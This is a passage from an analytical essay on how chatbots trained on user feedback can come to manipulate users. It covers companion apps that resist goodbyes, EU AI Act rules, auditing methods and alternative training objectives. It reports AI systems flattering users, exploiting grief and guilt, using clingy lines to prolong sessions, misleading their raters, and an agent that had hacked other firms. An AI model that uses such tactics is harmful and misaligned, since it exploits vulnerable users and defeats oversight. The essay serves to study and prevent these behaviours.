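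In Krueger and colleagues' terms, there seems to be an incentive to disempower people, but the study doesn't show that Claude learned to pursue it. The share of worrying conversations in the rated data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released new models. But the people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust chatbots more. The safest reading is that Claude was agreeable in a way that harmed a small share of users, and that their ratings would reward that agreeableness.

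The study also found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 conversation in 300, which gives some idea of how hard it would be to single out vulnerable users. If only those users rewarded harmful replies, a clue would have to be about 300 times as common among them as among everyone else before targeting them raised the expected score, using the same scoring as above. A user in an acute crisis may well give such a clue. But severe vulnerability isn't the same as liking harmful replies, so the real number could be quite different.

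### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The most openly manipulative messages come from companion apps, which offer artificial friends and partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

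| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were to claim that the companion would suffer, to hint at something the user would miss, and to describe holding the user back by the arm.

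In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion built by the researchers. When they said goodbye, it gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones copied from the apps. After the neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After the most effective manipulative reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed out of curiosity, and they didn't enjoy the conversation any more than people who got the neutral reply.

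The line worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Everyone received the same words, so the companion needed no model of the individual. When other participants read the exchange and imagined using the app, this line made them no more likely to want to quit or complain than a neutral goodbye did, although the messages about suffering and restraint did put people off. A company that trained on time spent in the app and watched for complaints would therefore probably end up with this line, even if no one there had thought of it.

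The audit can't establish why the apps sent these messages. De Freitas and colleagues suspect commercial design, because the apps earn money from engagement and the exception, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. But a company could have told its characters to be clingy, trained them on how long people stayed, or let them imitate romantic fiction, in which people often grab each other by the arm. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, which may well have had dramatic personalities.

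Williams and colleagues name Chai and Replika as platforms known to train on some form of user feedback, yet both had far lower rates than PolyBuzz and Talkie. If feedback training were the main cause, we might expect the reverse. This evidence is weak, because PolyBuzz and Talkie may use the same methods without saying so. Designers' choices probably best explain why the rates differ so much between apps, provided these include the choice of characters and of what to train on.

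### People who might have come to harm anyway

All three cases also fit a simpler explanation in which training on users' reactions does very little. In this account, language models learn to be warm and agreeable from human writing. People in trouble look for agreement, and some of them later come to harm, as they would have without a chatbot. Several findings support this explanation. Claude's users mostly asked for the validation they got, and the Llama model already tended to agree about politics before Williams and colleagues trained it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't know how much of chatbots' flattery comes from feedback training and how much from the human writing they first learned from.

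The argument is particularly strong for psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions. News reports have described people who became psychotic after long conversations with chatbots. Suppose that about 3 people in 10,000 have a first episode each year, roughly the rate that studies of diagnosed cases suggest. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. About 240,000 of those users would then have a first episode in any given year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have talked to it about their delusions, and the records would look alarming. A few hundred reported cases are therefore almost no evidence about whether chatbots cause psychosis.

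Whatever the base rate, someone who already believes that their colleagues are spying on them is worse off if a chatbot confirms it. They may wait longer before seeing a doctor, or confront the colleagues. This kind of harm wouldn't show up in the number of first episodes, so researchers would also have to measure how long episodes last and how soon people get treatment.

### What would tell the explanations apart

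A company could settle much of this by randomly assigning new users to versions of a chatbot that differ only in their training. One version would learn from users' own ratings, another from strangers' ratings of the same replies, and a third from no ratings. Random assignment would spread people who are prone to psychosis evenly across the groups, so the base rate couldn't explain a difference between them. With a million people and about 300 expected first episodes of psychosis a year in each group, the trial could detect an increase of about a quarter. The trial would need medical records, and the company would have to stop it as soon as one version looked harmful.

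If all three versions confirm people's delusions equally often, the habit comes from human writing or from some other part of training. If both versions trained on ratings do it more than the third, people like agreeable replies even when the replies are about somebody else. If training has created an incentive to influence users, the version trained on users' own ratings should do it the most, because only those ratings come from people whose state of mind the reply has changed. Strangers may also give worse ratings because they know less about the user's life, so the researchers should show them the full conversation. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* uses a similar comparison, counting a system as exploiting its users if it would have learned to act differently had its recommendations been unable to change them.

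The clingy goodbyes would be easier to explain, because a company could test earlier versions of its own model without the instructions that give each character its personality.

| Where the clinging comes from | Before training on users' reactions | After that training |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' reactions | Rare | Common |
| The instructions for each character | Rare | Rare |
| Imitation of human writing | Common | Common |

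The behavior in real apps may have more than one cause, in which case the rates would fall between these extremes. The test needs no human subjects because GPT-4o could play the user again. Outsiders can't run it, though, without the earlier versions and the character instructions.

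## Whether manipulation can be recognised and forbidden

Lawmakers can forbid companion apps from pressuring users to stay, even if outsiders cannot find out why the apps do it. The European Union has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI systems since February 2025, and AI developers have written their own rules. To enforce any of these rules, someone has to recognise manipulation. That is fairly easy when a chatbot lies or threatens, but much harder when it picks the most effective of several true sentences.

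### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act. A company breaks it only if four conditions hold together:

1. The company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
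4. The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission argues for a narrow reading of the ban because the fines are so high. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

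The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative". The Commission takes it to cover techniques designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend this. The Commission says a system could acquire such techniques by itself, either because its training data contains many examples of manipulation or because it learns to "game" human feedback. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated thumbs-up learned to do the latter. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against serious harm.

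The Commission also lists personalised manipulation as an example, meaning highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, a test borrowed from consumer law. When the messages are very personal, they may consider the effect on the particular individual instead. Otherwise, a company could defend a message about someone's dead father by pointing out that it wouldn't affect the average user. Personalised advertising remains legal as long as it doesn't use the forbidden techniques.

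### The appeal to the father under the ban

In the job-offer example, the chatbot sends R3, the appeal to the user's late father, because it predicts a thumbs-up. This plainly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is less clear. The reply is true and the user reads every word, so it is neither deceptive nor subliminal in the usual sense. It probably counts as manipulative, because it uses the user's grief to sway a decision about work. The developers could answer that their system was only trying to please people and that any manipulation was incidental. That defence would cover the move to another city, but not the appeal, because training directly rewarded it.

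The third condition depends on what users would have done without the reply. Of 100 such users, 50 would have accepted the job anyway, and 85 accept after reading R3. If R3 puts nobody off, it changes 35 decisions. Those 35 users are only 41 percent of the users who accept, so no single user could show that R3 probably changed their decision. But the Commission requires only that the technique is likely to distort behaviour, as consumer law does.

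The technique has to impair the person's ability to make an informed choice. Changing their decision isn't enough, since news that the employer was about to go bankrupt would change even more decisions. The Commission's idea of an informed choice includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour, and this user doesn't know how the chatbot came to mention their father. An authority could plausibly find the third condition met.

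R3 most likely falls outside the ban because it doesn't meet the fourth condition. Taking a job in another city isn't normally a harm, and the move may go well. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. The assessment would be different if the chatbot were pushing people to give up secure jobs for worthless ones.

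Alice's assistant, which soothed her instead of helping her eat well, is more likely to fall under the ban. The guidelines discuss a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and leads them into unhealthy habits. If serious illness is a likely result, the ban applies even if the company never wanted users to become ill.

The ban is harder to apply to small harms that affect many people. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be significant. A chatbot that talks a million people into wasting ten euros each costs them ten million euros in total, but it probably falls outside the ban, though consumer law might still apply.

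The ban will seem too weak to anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong even when it does no damage. The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts. It also permits companion apps built to be more engaging, unless they are likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The "one more thing" line that delayed goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would probably be legal.

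### Enforcement so far

About a year after the bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice. Enforcement has become more active since then, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained powers over the providers of general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must now address the risk of harmful manipulation, and that chatbots must tell users they are automated. This notice doesn't explain how a chatbot chooses its words.

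The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about the safety and security of models and another about copyright and training data. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. As reported, neither the requests nor the investigation is about chatbots that manipulate their users.

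Members of the public can complain, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions new online tools for complaints and whistleblowing. But the user who received R3 gave it a thumbs-up. A case is more likely to start with an employee who has seen what the training rewards than with a user the chatbot has steered.

### The rules developers write for their models

Developers' own rules forbid manipulation whether or not it causes serious harm. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the model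 to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and they count selective emphasis as steering.

Under Anthropic's rule, the appeal to the father is acceptable only if he is relevant to the decision. He might be, if the user had said they wanted to follow his example. OpenAI's rule fits the case less well because, although R3 is selective, the chatbot has no agenda about where the user lives.

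Anthropic's warning sign looks better suited to selection by predicted effect. If the chatbot added a note that it had brought up the father because it expected the user to like that, the appeal would be much less persuasive. A similar note under the news of the employer's bankruptcy would change nothing, because the news is a good reason regardless of why the chatbot mentioned it.

However, a model can apply this test only if it can identify why it is saying something. After reinforcement learning, it may be unable to tell where its preference for fathers came from. It might sincerely report that it wanted to comfort the user, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbots justified their harmful replies.

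A separate selector creates a bigger gap. In a set-up like Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiment, the model that writes the candidate replies could follow its rules in every one, and the selector would still choose among them by effect. The rule therefore has to bind the developers too, since they know what the selector rewards. Publishing that information in general terms isn't enough. Meta's researchers openly described training a chatbot on predicted heart reactions, but a user reading a warm reply is unlikely to have that paper in mind.

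### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm that laws and tests can target. *Outcome harm* comes from what a person comes to believe or do. *Process harm* comes from the manipulation itself, which damages the person's autonomy or the soundness of their thinking whatever they decide. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm, as when someone follows sound diet advice and goes on to develop an eating disorder.

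Article 5(1)(a) requires both kinds, which explains why it misses so much.

| Case | Process harm | Outcome harm | Could the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound diet advice that leads to an eating disorder | No | Yes | No |
| The appeal to the father, if the move goes well | Probably | No | No |
| Alice's assistant, if she becomes seriously ill | Probably | Yes | Yes |

El-Sayed and colleagues recommend paying more attention to how a model influences people, because developers can't easily predict the outcomes. Encouragement to count calories, for example, can help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can look for features of a model that contribute to manipulation, such as flattery, false claims of expertise, fearmongering, cherry-picked facts and pretended feelings.

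They don't rank personalisation itself high among the dangers. Fitting a good argument to a person can even be part of respecting them, as when a chatbot recommends a break to someone with a history of burnout. But personalisation makes manipulative techniques more effective, because a system that can identify anxious users can target them with frightening messages.

### What the measurements can detect

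Researchers who measure process harm usually label the tactics in the text. This works for blatant cases, such as a companion that describes grabbing a user by the arm, but works badly for subtle ones. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 100 replies from a chatbot with a hidden objective. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A language model given the same task scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against them, so a developer who relied on it to find manipulative replies might do little better than picking replies at random.

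Researchers can instead measure how far a conversation changes people's beliefs, as the persuasion trials did. This measures influence, which isn't always manipulation, since an honest chatbot with good arguments also changes beliefs. Researchers therefore have to decide separately whether the change was bad, or whether the chatbot caused it in a bad way.

Composite scores can hide this decision. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people twelve tasks with manipulative or neutral replies and combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into an index of vulnerability. The index averaged 0.58 for replies that invoked authority and 0.22 for neutral ones. This result is suggestive at best, because the researchers devised the index themselves and report its correlation with the strength of the manipulation as 0.71 in one passage and 0.90 in another.

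Google DeepMind measures manipulation against a threshold. Since September 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has covered models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company tested for harmful manipulation with human participants in 2026. The threshold concerns what a model can do in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm, so a chatbot could stay far below it and still use the appeal to the father on every user whose father has died.

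### Warning people during the conversation

Smith and colleagues also tested whether people resist manipulation better when it is pointed out to them. They recruited 488 American adults, who each chose a topic they felt unsure about and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions about money. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative replies.

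After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click the tag to highlight the relevant phrase and read an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary kept count over the whole conversation.

| | Ordinary window | With DISARM |
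|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the harmful belief, out of 100 points | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions, out of 7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| How biased the advice seemed, out of 7 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Rise in confidence about the belief, out of 100 points | 11.2 | 10.7 |

The shift in belief was 78 percent smaller with the warnings, which were only a few tags and a notice. This suggests that much of the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing what it was doing. However, people's stated intention to follow the advice fell less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics did.

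Participants challenged the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6 percent of their messages, even though they could see the tags. They argued with its claims in 28 percent and went along without any resistance in about 40 percent. People who resisted less tended to shift more, but they may have found the advice more convincing to begin with.

The experiment does not show how well such warnings would work on a mostly honest chatbot. Everyone who saw them was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so distrusting everything it said was a good strategy. A trial that added the same notice to an honest chatbot would show whether people learn to tell good advice from bad or just ignore all of it. Testing the notice without the tags would also help, since the notice alone might account for much of the effect.

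DISARM's tags also came from an unusually good source, the chatbot's own plans. Because labelling replies from the text alone had proved unreliable, the researchers had the chatbot plan each reply in advance, including which tactic it would use and for what purpose, and the interface took its labels from the plan. A chatbot that has drifted into flattery through training on ratings makes no such plan, so an interface like this would have no source for its labels.

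### When every message is innocent

Anna booked her knee operation because of the chatbot's sentence about the dog, and that sentence would pass all of these tests. A classifier would find no manipulative tactic in it, and a trial would show that it raised bookings, as any good reason might. If the chatbot did something wrong, it was choosing the sentence by simulating Anna's reaction. Neither the text nor its effect can reveal that, so an investigator needs evidence of how the chatbot chose the sentence.

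If a system compares candidate replies as it talks, the developer can save the rejected ones along with their scores. In the job example, this log would show that the chatbot sent the reply that a reader with no stake ranked last of four. One such case proves little because readers disagree, but thousands would be more informative. A system that selects for quality should send the readers' favourite far more than a quarter of the time. If it does so only a quarter of the time, it is selecting for something unrelated to quality, and if less often, for something that conflicts with quality.

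A model trained by reinforcement learning leaves no rejected candidates behind. But an auditor who has copies from before and after the training can work out what the training favoured, by turning round the formula for the best policy. For two replies, A and B,

reward of A − reward of B = β × [log(new A ÷ old A) − log(new B ÷ old B)]

where "new" and "old" are the probabilities of each reply after and before training. In the job example, training raised the appeal to the father from 25 to 64 percent and cut the balanced list from 25 to 9 percent. With β at 0.1, the difference in reward is 0.1 × [0.94 + 1.02], or about 0.20. This matches the gap between their predicted thumbs-up, 0.80 and 0.60, which the auditor never saw.

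Real training only approximates the formula, and a higher reward could still mean that users found the reply more helpful. The auditor would therefore have to check many pairs of replies against the judgements of disinterested readers. In the example, those readers score the balanced list 0.30 higher, while the training favours the appeal by 0.20. If such reversals recurred when people were grieving or afraid, they would be good evidence that the training rewarded something other than advice.

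An auditor can compare what a chatbot tells different users without access to its training. The auditor could send the same question about the job many times, adding in half the cases that the user finds it hard to say no when they feel guilty. That detail is not a reason for or against moving, so an honest adviser's recommendation shouldn't depend on it. Suppose the chatbot appeals to guilt in 64 percent of its replies to users who mention guilt and in 25 percent of its replies to the others. By the usual rule of thumb, about 26 replies to each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

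This test is easy to run, but the auditor has to guess which detail matters. Standard tests missed the targeted harm in Williams and colleagues' experiment for the same reason. The comparison also fails if the system sends everyone the same reply, as a hospital might after testing its wording on patients in general.

A model's internal states could in principle supply the most direct evidence of manipulation. A considerate adviser also needs information about the user, so finding it there wouldn't be enough. Researchers would have to find the model's prediction of how the user will react, alter it, and see whether the reply changes. If the appeal to the father disappeared when the model no longer predicted that the user would like it, that prediction had produced the appeal. Nobody can yet run this test reliably for a whole conversation.

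For now, the developers' own records are probably the best evidence. Mondaq notes that the AI Office can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over documents, and can evaluate a model itself if the information provided is insufficient. Those documents might record exactly what the training rewarded. But if they say only that a company trained its chatbot for "user satisfaction", an investigator will still have to run the comparisons, because that phrase could describe a chatbot that gives good advice or one that manipulates users by bringing up their dead fathers.

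## What a training objective that respects mental autonomy would need

A developer could make much of this investigation unnecessary by training the chatbot on a better objective than user satisfaction, which a chatbot can raise by changing the user as well as by helping them. There are at least five ways to separate helping the user from changing them: change who rates the replies, penalise changes to the user, give no credit for ratings gained through such changes, ask whether the user endorses the changes, or choose the content of a reply without predicting the user's reaction.

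The job offer is a test of all five. When the chatbot's objective is the user's predicted thumbs-up, it sends R3, the appeal to the late father, which raises the chance that the user accepts from 0.50 to 0.85.

### A reader with no stake

The simplest change is to keep ratings but take them from somebody who doesn't have to live with the decision. If q(m) is the score that such a reader gives to message m, the rule is

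score(m) = q(m)

In the job example, the balanced list, R1, scores highest, at 0.90, and acceptance stays at 0.50. Reinforcement learning again gives a less extreme result. With β at 0.1, the chatbot sends R1 about 49 percent of the time and the appeal only 2 percent. Acceptance averages about 0.54, compared with 0.77 after training on thumbs-up.

This works because the appeal doesn't stir up the reader's feelings about their own father. But training now rewards the chatbot for changing the reader's state of mind instead. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues warn that a language model may learn to win over its raters by flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. Using a disinterested reader protects well against flattery of the user but poorly against false authority. Suppose the chatbot claims, with no evidence, that most people who turn down such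 offers regret it within a year. If the reader can't check this and gives it 0.93, the chatbot will send it, and the user probably can't check it either. The models that Wen and colleagues studied misled their checkers in much the same way.

The reader also doesn't know what this user needs. The user may have told the chatbot months ago that their father turned down a similar job, regretted it, and asked them not to do the same. An answer that mentions him could then be good advice, but a reader who sees only the question would still prefer the list. The developer could show the reader the whole history, but that would considerably reduce the user's privacy.

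Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes a broader version of this complaint. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful qualifications, a chatbot trained on the average will be direct with everyone. She argues that this is also a kind of manipulation, because it pushes people towards the majority's norms. She cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Calling this manipulation seems a stretch, but the finding is a reason to be wary of readers who reward balance for its own sake.

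### A penalty for changing the person

Another approach keeps the user's own rating and subtracts something when the system changes what they want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this on simulated users of a content feed. They trained a neural network on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then trained recommenders on a score with three parts:

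score = engagement given current preferences + ν₁ × engagement given initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement given natural preferences

The last two parts measure how much the same items would have engaged the person if the person hadn't changed, or had changed only "naturally", meaning without a recommender. Since nobody can observe natural change, Carroll and colleagues approximated it by showing simulated users random items. The numbers ν₁ and ν₂ set the weights, and in the experiments all three parts counted equally.

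| How the preferences that judge the items arose | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Under the recommender itself | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences, unchanged | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained without the penalty engaged simulated users very well after changing their preferences, but its recommendations would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalty reduced current engagement by about 30 percent and removed most of this gap. It worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a learned model of the users instead of on the simulated users. However, they had designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement, and real preferences are likely to be harder to predict.

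For the job offer, a simpler formula is enough:

score = thumbs-up − λ × |acceptance − 0.50|

The bars mean the size of the difference in either direction, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The penalty here applies to a change in a decision, though a developer could apply it to a change in values in the same way. The appeal to the father gains 0.20 in thumbs-up over the balanced list and shifts acceptance by 0.35. It therefore scores higher overall when λ is below 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.57, and the balanced list scores higher above that.

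Now suppose the employer is insolvent. A reply that says so would lower the probability of acceptance to 0.10, and users would give that reply a thumbs-up with probability 0.75.

| Reply | Thumbs-up | Acceptance | Score with λ = 0.3 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: balanced list | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.60** | **0.60** |
| R2: opening on regret | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| R3: appeal to the father | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
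| R4: advice to ask residents | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| News of the insolvency | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The chatbot appeals to the father when the penalty is light, and sends the balanced list without mentioning the insolvency when the penalty is heavy. No value of λ gets it to send the news, because the news is rated lower than the appeal and affects the decision more. The penalty depends only on the size of the change, not on the reason for it.

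Using the natural baseline instead could help. Carroll and colleagues added it partly because they didn't want a system to keep people's preferences fixed. For the job offer, this baseline would be whatever the user would have decided after talking to friends for a fortnight. If a friend would have told them about the insolvency, the baseline falls to 0.10 and the penalty favours telling the truth. If nobody would have, the baseline stays at 0.50 and the penalty discourages the chatbot from passing on information the user can't get elsewhere.

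A natural baseline also involves value judgements that are easy to miss. Carroll and colleagues ask in their 2023 paper on manipulation what should happen if people would have become more polarised without the system. To compute the penalty, the developer must also predict each user's decision fairly well, which requires the kind of detailed user model that other researchers want to restrict.

### No credit for ratings gained through a changed mind

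Farquhar, Carey and Everitt take a different approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Their method allows the system to change the person but gives it nothing for doing so. It begins with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. A message can affect the user's rating along two paths:

- message → rating
- message → state of mind → rating

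The user's state of mind is what they call "delicate". It is hard to say which states a system should aim for, and a system that aims at one can easily do harm. The method removes the arrow from the message to the state of mind when it calculates the score, though not in the real world. If m₀ is a plain default message and s'₀ is the state in which it would leave the user, the rule is

score(m) = g(s'₀, m)

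Here g is the function from the earlier derivation that turns a state of mind and a message into a rating. The formula is the rating the user would give m if reading it had affected them no more than the default message does.

In this example, the balanced list is the default. A calm user would give the list a thumbs-up with probability 0.60, and the probability for the appeal to the father is 0.55. If the same user's probabilities are 0.58 for the opening on regret and 0.50 for the advice to ask residents, the chatbot sends the balanced list because its probability is highest. The developer doesn't have to choose a λ or decide how large a change is acceptable.

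To compute this score, the developer has to divide the user's mind into parts and decide which are delicate. If the user's beliefs about the employer are delicate, the chatbot gets no credit for how news of the insolvency changes them. If only the user's feelings are delicate, the chatbot gets full credit for the news. The developer also has to estimate a rating that nobody can observe directly, because the appeal has already moved the real user by the time they rate it. According to *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, experiments can't identify these effects over more than one step without further assumptions, though a good enough simulation can. A disinterested reader's rating is a rough substitute, because the appeal has little effect on that reader's feelings.

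Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent trained with the path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

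This last detail matters for the job offer because some users will already be grieving when they open the chat, and the default message will leave them that way. The appeal may then score 0.80 without the chatbot having changed their feelings. The objective still rewards the chatbot for exploiting existing grief, even though it gives the chatbot no reason to create it.

The objective can also produce the same change as a side effect. Suppose the reply that opens by mentioning regret is shorter than the others, and a calm user would give it 0.65 for that reason. The chatbot sends it and acceptance rises to 0.70, even though the fear of regret contributed nothing to the reply's score. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily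 under pressure in the right places but survives rough handling.

Users' tastes in the simulated content feed drifted somewhat even when the feed recommended articles at random. In this simulation, the method added less than 15 percent to training time and did not meaningfully reduce accuracy.

### Whether the person would endorse the change

A developer could instead ask the person whose mind is at stake. The rule is to prefer the replies whose influence they would endorse on reflection:

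score(m) = R_θ(m)

R is how highly the person values the reply and its effects, and θ is the version of them who judges. Most of the difficulty is in choosing θ. Suppose 85 percent of users would approve of the balanced list beforehand and 80 percent would a year later. Suppose also that 30 percent would approve of the appeal to the father beforehand and 90 percent would a year later, when they have settled in the new city and like to think he would be proud. The chatbot then sends the balanced list if the earlier self judges and the appeal if the later self does.

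Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives in their 2024 paper. Most differ in which version of the user's preferences they count. Using the user's later preferences leaves the system free to change them, as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories showed. Using the earlier preferences looks safer but has its own problems.

In one version of their example, Alice also tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant that serves only Alice's earlier wishes would refuse. This could be loyal if she is having a weak moment, but it is paternalistic if she has thought it over and changed her mind. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* lists "overprotection", or intervening enough to undermine the user's agency, among the ways a supportive chatbot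 can fail. A developer who watches only for pressure and flattery could easily miss overprotection.

Training a system to serve a person's earlier preferences can even reward it for changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his present ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he was miserable. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a system can also lock people into preferences that they then sincerely repeat.

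The developer could avoid choosing one self by giving every self a veto. Carroll and colleagues propose that the system should act only when every version of the person that it could bring about would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. This seems to handle the job offer well. The rule would block the appeal because the earlier self objects, and it would allow the news of the insolvency if both selves are glad to have it. That is an improvement on the shift penalty, which suppressed the news.

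A system that must satisfy every version of a person it could bring about can do very little. A chatbot could bring about many versions, including one who never wants to hear bad news. If a reply has a 95 percent chance of satisfying each version and there are 20 of them, it has only a 36 percent chance of satisfying them all, assuming that their views are independent. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this requirement. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

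Asking users about the influence in advance is more practical. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. The company may not like the answer, and some people will ask for influence that nobody should provide.

### Content first, then wording

The remaining proposal limits the information available at each stage of writing a reply. One part of the system chooses what to say from the user's question, the relevant facts and the user's stated goals. It has no access to predictions of how the user will react. Another part then uses the user model to make the chosen content easy to understand. If c is the content and w is the wording, the rules are

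c* = the content with the highest q(c), given the question, the facts and the stated goals

w* = the wording of c* that this user is most likely to understand

In the job example, the first stage chooses the balanced list, or the news of the insolvency if there is any. The second stage might explain a pension scheme in plainer words to someone who has never had one. The system mentions the father only if the user has said that he matters to the decision. This is much less restrictive than the behaviorist genie, because the system may know what the person wants and understands, but it can't choose its advice based on what would please or move them.

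Gârbacea makes a similar distinction. She would let models personalise style, tone, length and technical level, require safeguards for sensitive or emotional topics, and keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. But she also lists emphasis as safe to personalise, which is too permissive. A rule that protects only the facts would allow R2, which differs from the balanced list only in emphasis yet raises acceptance to 0.70.

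The rule that wording may serve only comprehension is stricter, but it can also let manipulation through. If the developer measures comprehension with a quiz, vivid messages may score higher because people remember them. Suppose that users answer 80 percent of the questions correctly after the balanced list and 85 percent after the version that opens on regret. The second stage will then choose the version that opens on regret, and manipulative wording will count as good teaching. It would help to require that users understand the reasons for and against equally well, but there is still no sharp boundary between content and wording. Jones and Bergen similarly think that rational and manipulative persuasion can shade into each other when someone selects facts to support a case.

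The content also needs a score, q. If a disinterested reader assigns it, anything that fools that reader will score well. If it comes from users' ratings, the first stage can learn what pleases people in general without access to a user model, so separating the stages achieves very little.

The content-first rule would also make chatbots somewhat less tactful. A nurse with bad news thinks about how the patient will take it, and may wait until the patient's daughter arrives. A chatbot that can't predict distress will sometimes be blunt. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) takes the opposite approach, describing a way to train assistants on conversations with simulated users whose mental states are part of the training data. The paper acknowledges that systems built to infer goals, beliefs and feelings could enable targeted persuasion and dependency, and that it did not test for manipulation. It aims to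 make assistants more considerate, which the content-first rule would partly prevent.

### Teaching and therapy

All five proposals must handle cases where the purpose is to change the person. The maths tutoring program that Carroll and colleagues describe, for example, would be useless if its pupils' beliefs stayed the same.

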